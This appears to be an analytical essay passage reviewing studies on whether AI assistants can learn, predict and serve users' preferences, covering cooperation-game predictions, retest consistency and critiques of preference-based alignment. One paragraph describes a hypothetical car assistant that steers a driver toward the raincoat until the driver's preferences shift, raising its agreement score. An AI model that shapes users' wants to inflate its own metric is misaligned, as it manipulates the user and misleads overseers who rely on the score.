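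This experiment shows that training can give a model a known preference, at least in one small model and for one kind of choice. It doesn't help identify the preference, because a client who describes herself as "fairly cautious" hasn't given a value for β. If she had, a spreadsheet could rank the portfolios without a language model. Fine-tuning would be worth its cost if the attitude carried over to decisions that the formula doesn't cover, such as whether to insure a phone or accept a riskier job. Buchanan and Foster don't answer that question. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* notes that training a separate model for each customer would be expensive.

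### Predicting what real users do

Few studies compare a model's picture of a user with what that user later does. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a game in which a person and an AI agent each decide whether to cooperate. Each player gets two points if both cooperate and none if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets three points and the other gets none. Forty-two people from a Chinese university played six rounds with each of five agents and could talk to the agent before each decision. Eight open-weight models, with reasoning switched off, then tried to predict the person's decisions from the earlier rounds, the conversation, or both.

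Past decisions were the better guide. Given one round of cooperation and one of defection, the models rated cooperation as more likely in the right round 80 per cent of the time when they had only the record of decisions, and 70 per cent when they had only the dialogue. Having both gave 79 per cent. The dialogue did change the predictions, as the accuracy figures for rounds in which the person announced a decision show:

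| | Without the round's dialogue | With it |
|---|---|---|
| All announced decisions | 73% | 74% |
| The person did as announced | 76% | 95% |
| The person did the opposite | 65% | 17% |

The models mostly believed what people told the agent. This helped when people were truthful and hurt when they weren't, and the two effects almost cancelled out. In the hardest cases, people announced a decision they had not yet made in that game, and they followed through 40 per cent of the time. The models estimated the chance at 13 per cent without the dialogue and 69 per cent with it, so reading the conversation replaced an underestimate with an overestimate of about the same size.

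People in this game had a reason to mislead the agent, since a false promise of cooperation could win them three points. A traveller briefing their own booking agent has no such reason, so false statements should be rarer. But people also misdescribe themselves unintentionally. Someone who asks a grocery agent for healthy food may have bought biscuits every week for a year, and a model that trusts the request over the purchase history will stop ordering biscuits. Zhang and colleagues sensibly recommend weighing what users say against their earlier decisions, but the grocery agent still has to decide whether the user is wrong about their own tastes or wants to change them.

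Checking models against each other is a poor substitute for checking them against people. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) asked models and people to judge which of two AI responses a described user would prefer. On ordinary prompts, models agreed with people 89.5 per cent of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other. On prompts adapted to a particular user, models agreed with people 50 per cent of the time, and people agreed with each other 40 per cent of the time. The models agreed with each other on all of these adapted cases, but the researchers had selected the cases for that reason, and the sample was very small. Even so, a developer who only compared one model's judgements with another's would have seen perfect agreement on cases where people often disagreed.

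A description can change what an agent does without making its choices match the user's preferences. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, Gebreegziabher, Yoo and Chen (2026) gave web agents 14 tasks, such as shopping and finding housing. Agents with no preferences to follow took the shortest route to finishing the task, while agents given preferences made more use of the matching search filters. This is a good sign, but an agent can set every filter correctly and still pick a flat that the user would have turned down.

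### How often users agree with themselves

No model can match a user perfectly if the user gives different answers on different days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses and repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74 per cent when they had originally called one response much better, and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better.

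It is tempting to conclude that no model could score above 68 per cent, but the limit may be higher. Suppose a person gives their usual answer with probability q each time, independently. Two sessions agree when both answers are usual or both are unusual:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68, which gives q = 0.8.

A model that always predicted the usual answer would then be right 80 per cent of the time. This is higher than the 68 per cent agreement between the person's two sessions because the model's answers contain no noise, while both sessions do. If the person instead has a fixed answer to 36 per cent of the questions and tosses a coin for the rest, two sessions still agree 68 per cent of the time, but no model could be right more often than that. If people's preferences were stable over the three days, the ceiling lies between 68 and 80 per cent. With only 75 comparisons, the 68 per cent figure is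 uncertain by at least ten points either way.

The researchers kept only the "much better" judgements for testing models. This makes the test cleaner but removes the close calls, where models' choices are least stable. Reporting both sets of results, each with its own retest figure, would be more informative.

The car study didn't have the user sort a second time, so we can't say how many of GPT-4's misses were the model's errors. This user would probably have repeated their choices more often than the ten people above, because choosing between an umbrella and a set of keys in the rain is much easier than choosing between two essays. In discussing their own results, Ford and colleagues point out that people's stated prices also change with the wording of the question. A developer therefore needs to know whether models are *less* consistent than the people they stand in for, which we could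 find out by putting the same 300 questions to people.

Some apparent inconsistency may come from the questionnaire, because forced choices hide the pairs of options that people can't compare. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the data used to train AI systems usually hide these pairs too. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) adds that studying more forced choices cannot reveal them.

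### Whether preferences are the right target

An assistant that matched its user's preferences perfectly might still not serve the user well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, often on the spot, and revise them as they learn. Preferences in one setting may not carry over to another, and some harm other people. The paper proposes holding an assistant to the standards of its role instead. On this account, a good assistant does not assume it knows what the user wants, leaves hard choices to the user, and may put the user's deeper values ahead of an immediate request.

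Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, make a similar criticism of recommender systems. Researchers usually justify these systems by saying that they estimate what users prefer and that satisfying those preferences is good for users, but Khosrowi and Beck find no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related. Such an account is needed because a person who watches videos until three in the morning has chosen each of them, but may wish the next day that the system had offered none. The problem also appears in AI alignment research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

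An assistant can also change the preferences it is supposed to serve. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a measure of satisfied preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects its users from one that shapes what they come to want. Suppose the car assistant always recommends the raincoat to a driver who likes the umbrella equally. After a year, the driver may prefer the raincoat. The agreement score then goes up, although the assistant has learned nothing. Recording the driver's ranking before the assistant is first used would reveal the change, but not settle whether the old ranking or the new one should count.

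Defenders of preferences can reply that most of these worries are about assistants with a much wider scope. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preference matching for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. They also say that an assistant trained to meet the standards of its role still has to learn what each user prefers. An agent that is honest, modest and respectful but books the wrong flight has not done its job, so agreement scores are still necessary, even if they are not sufficient.

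Defenders can also propose that an agent aim at what the user would prefer if better informed, for example by not booking a cheap flight whose overnight layover the user has overlooked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution, because it deals with ignorance but not with real changes in people's values. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* objects to their own proposal on the grounds that the standards of a role can conflict in ways that leave no best option, just as a person's values can. An assistant may have to choose between respecting a user's request and protecting their long-term interests, and the idea of a good assistant doesn't always determine which comes first.

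The reply seems to me too strong to dismiss for most choices that a car assistant or a flight-booking agent makes, but unconvincing for the hard ones.
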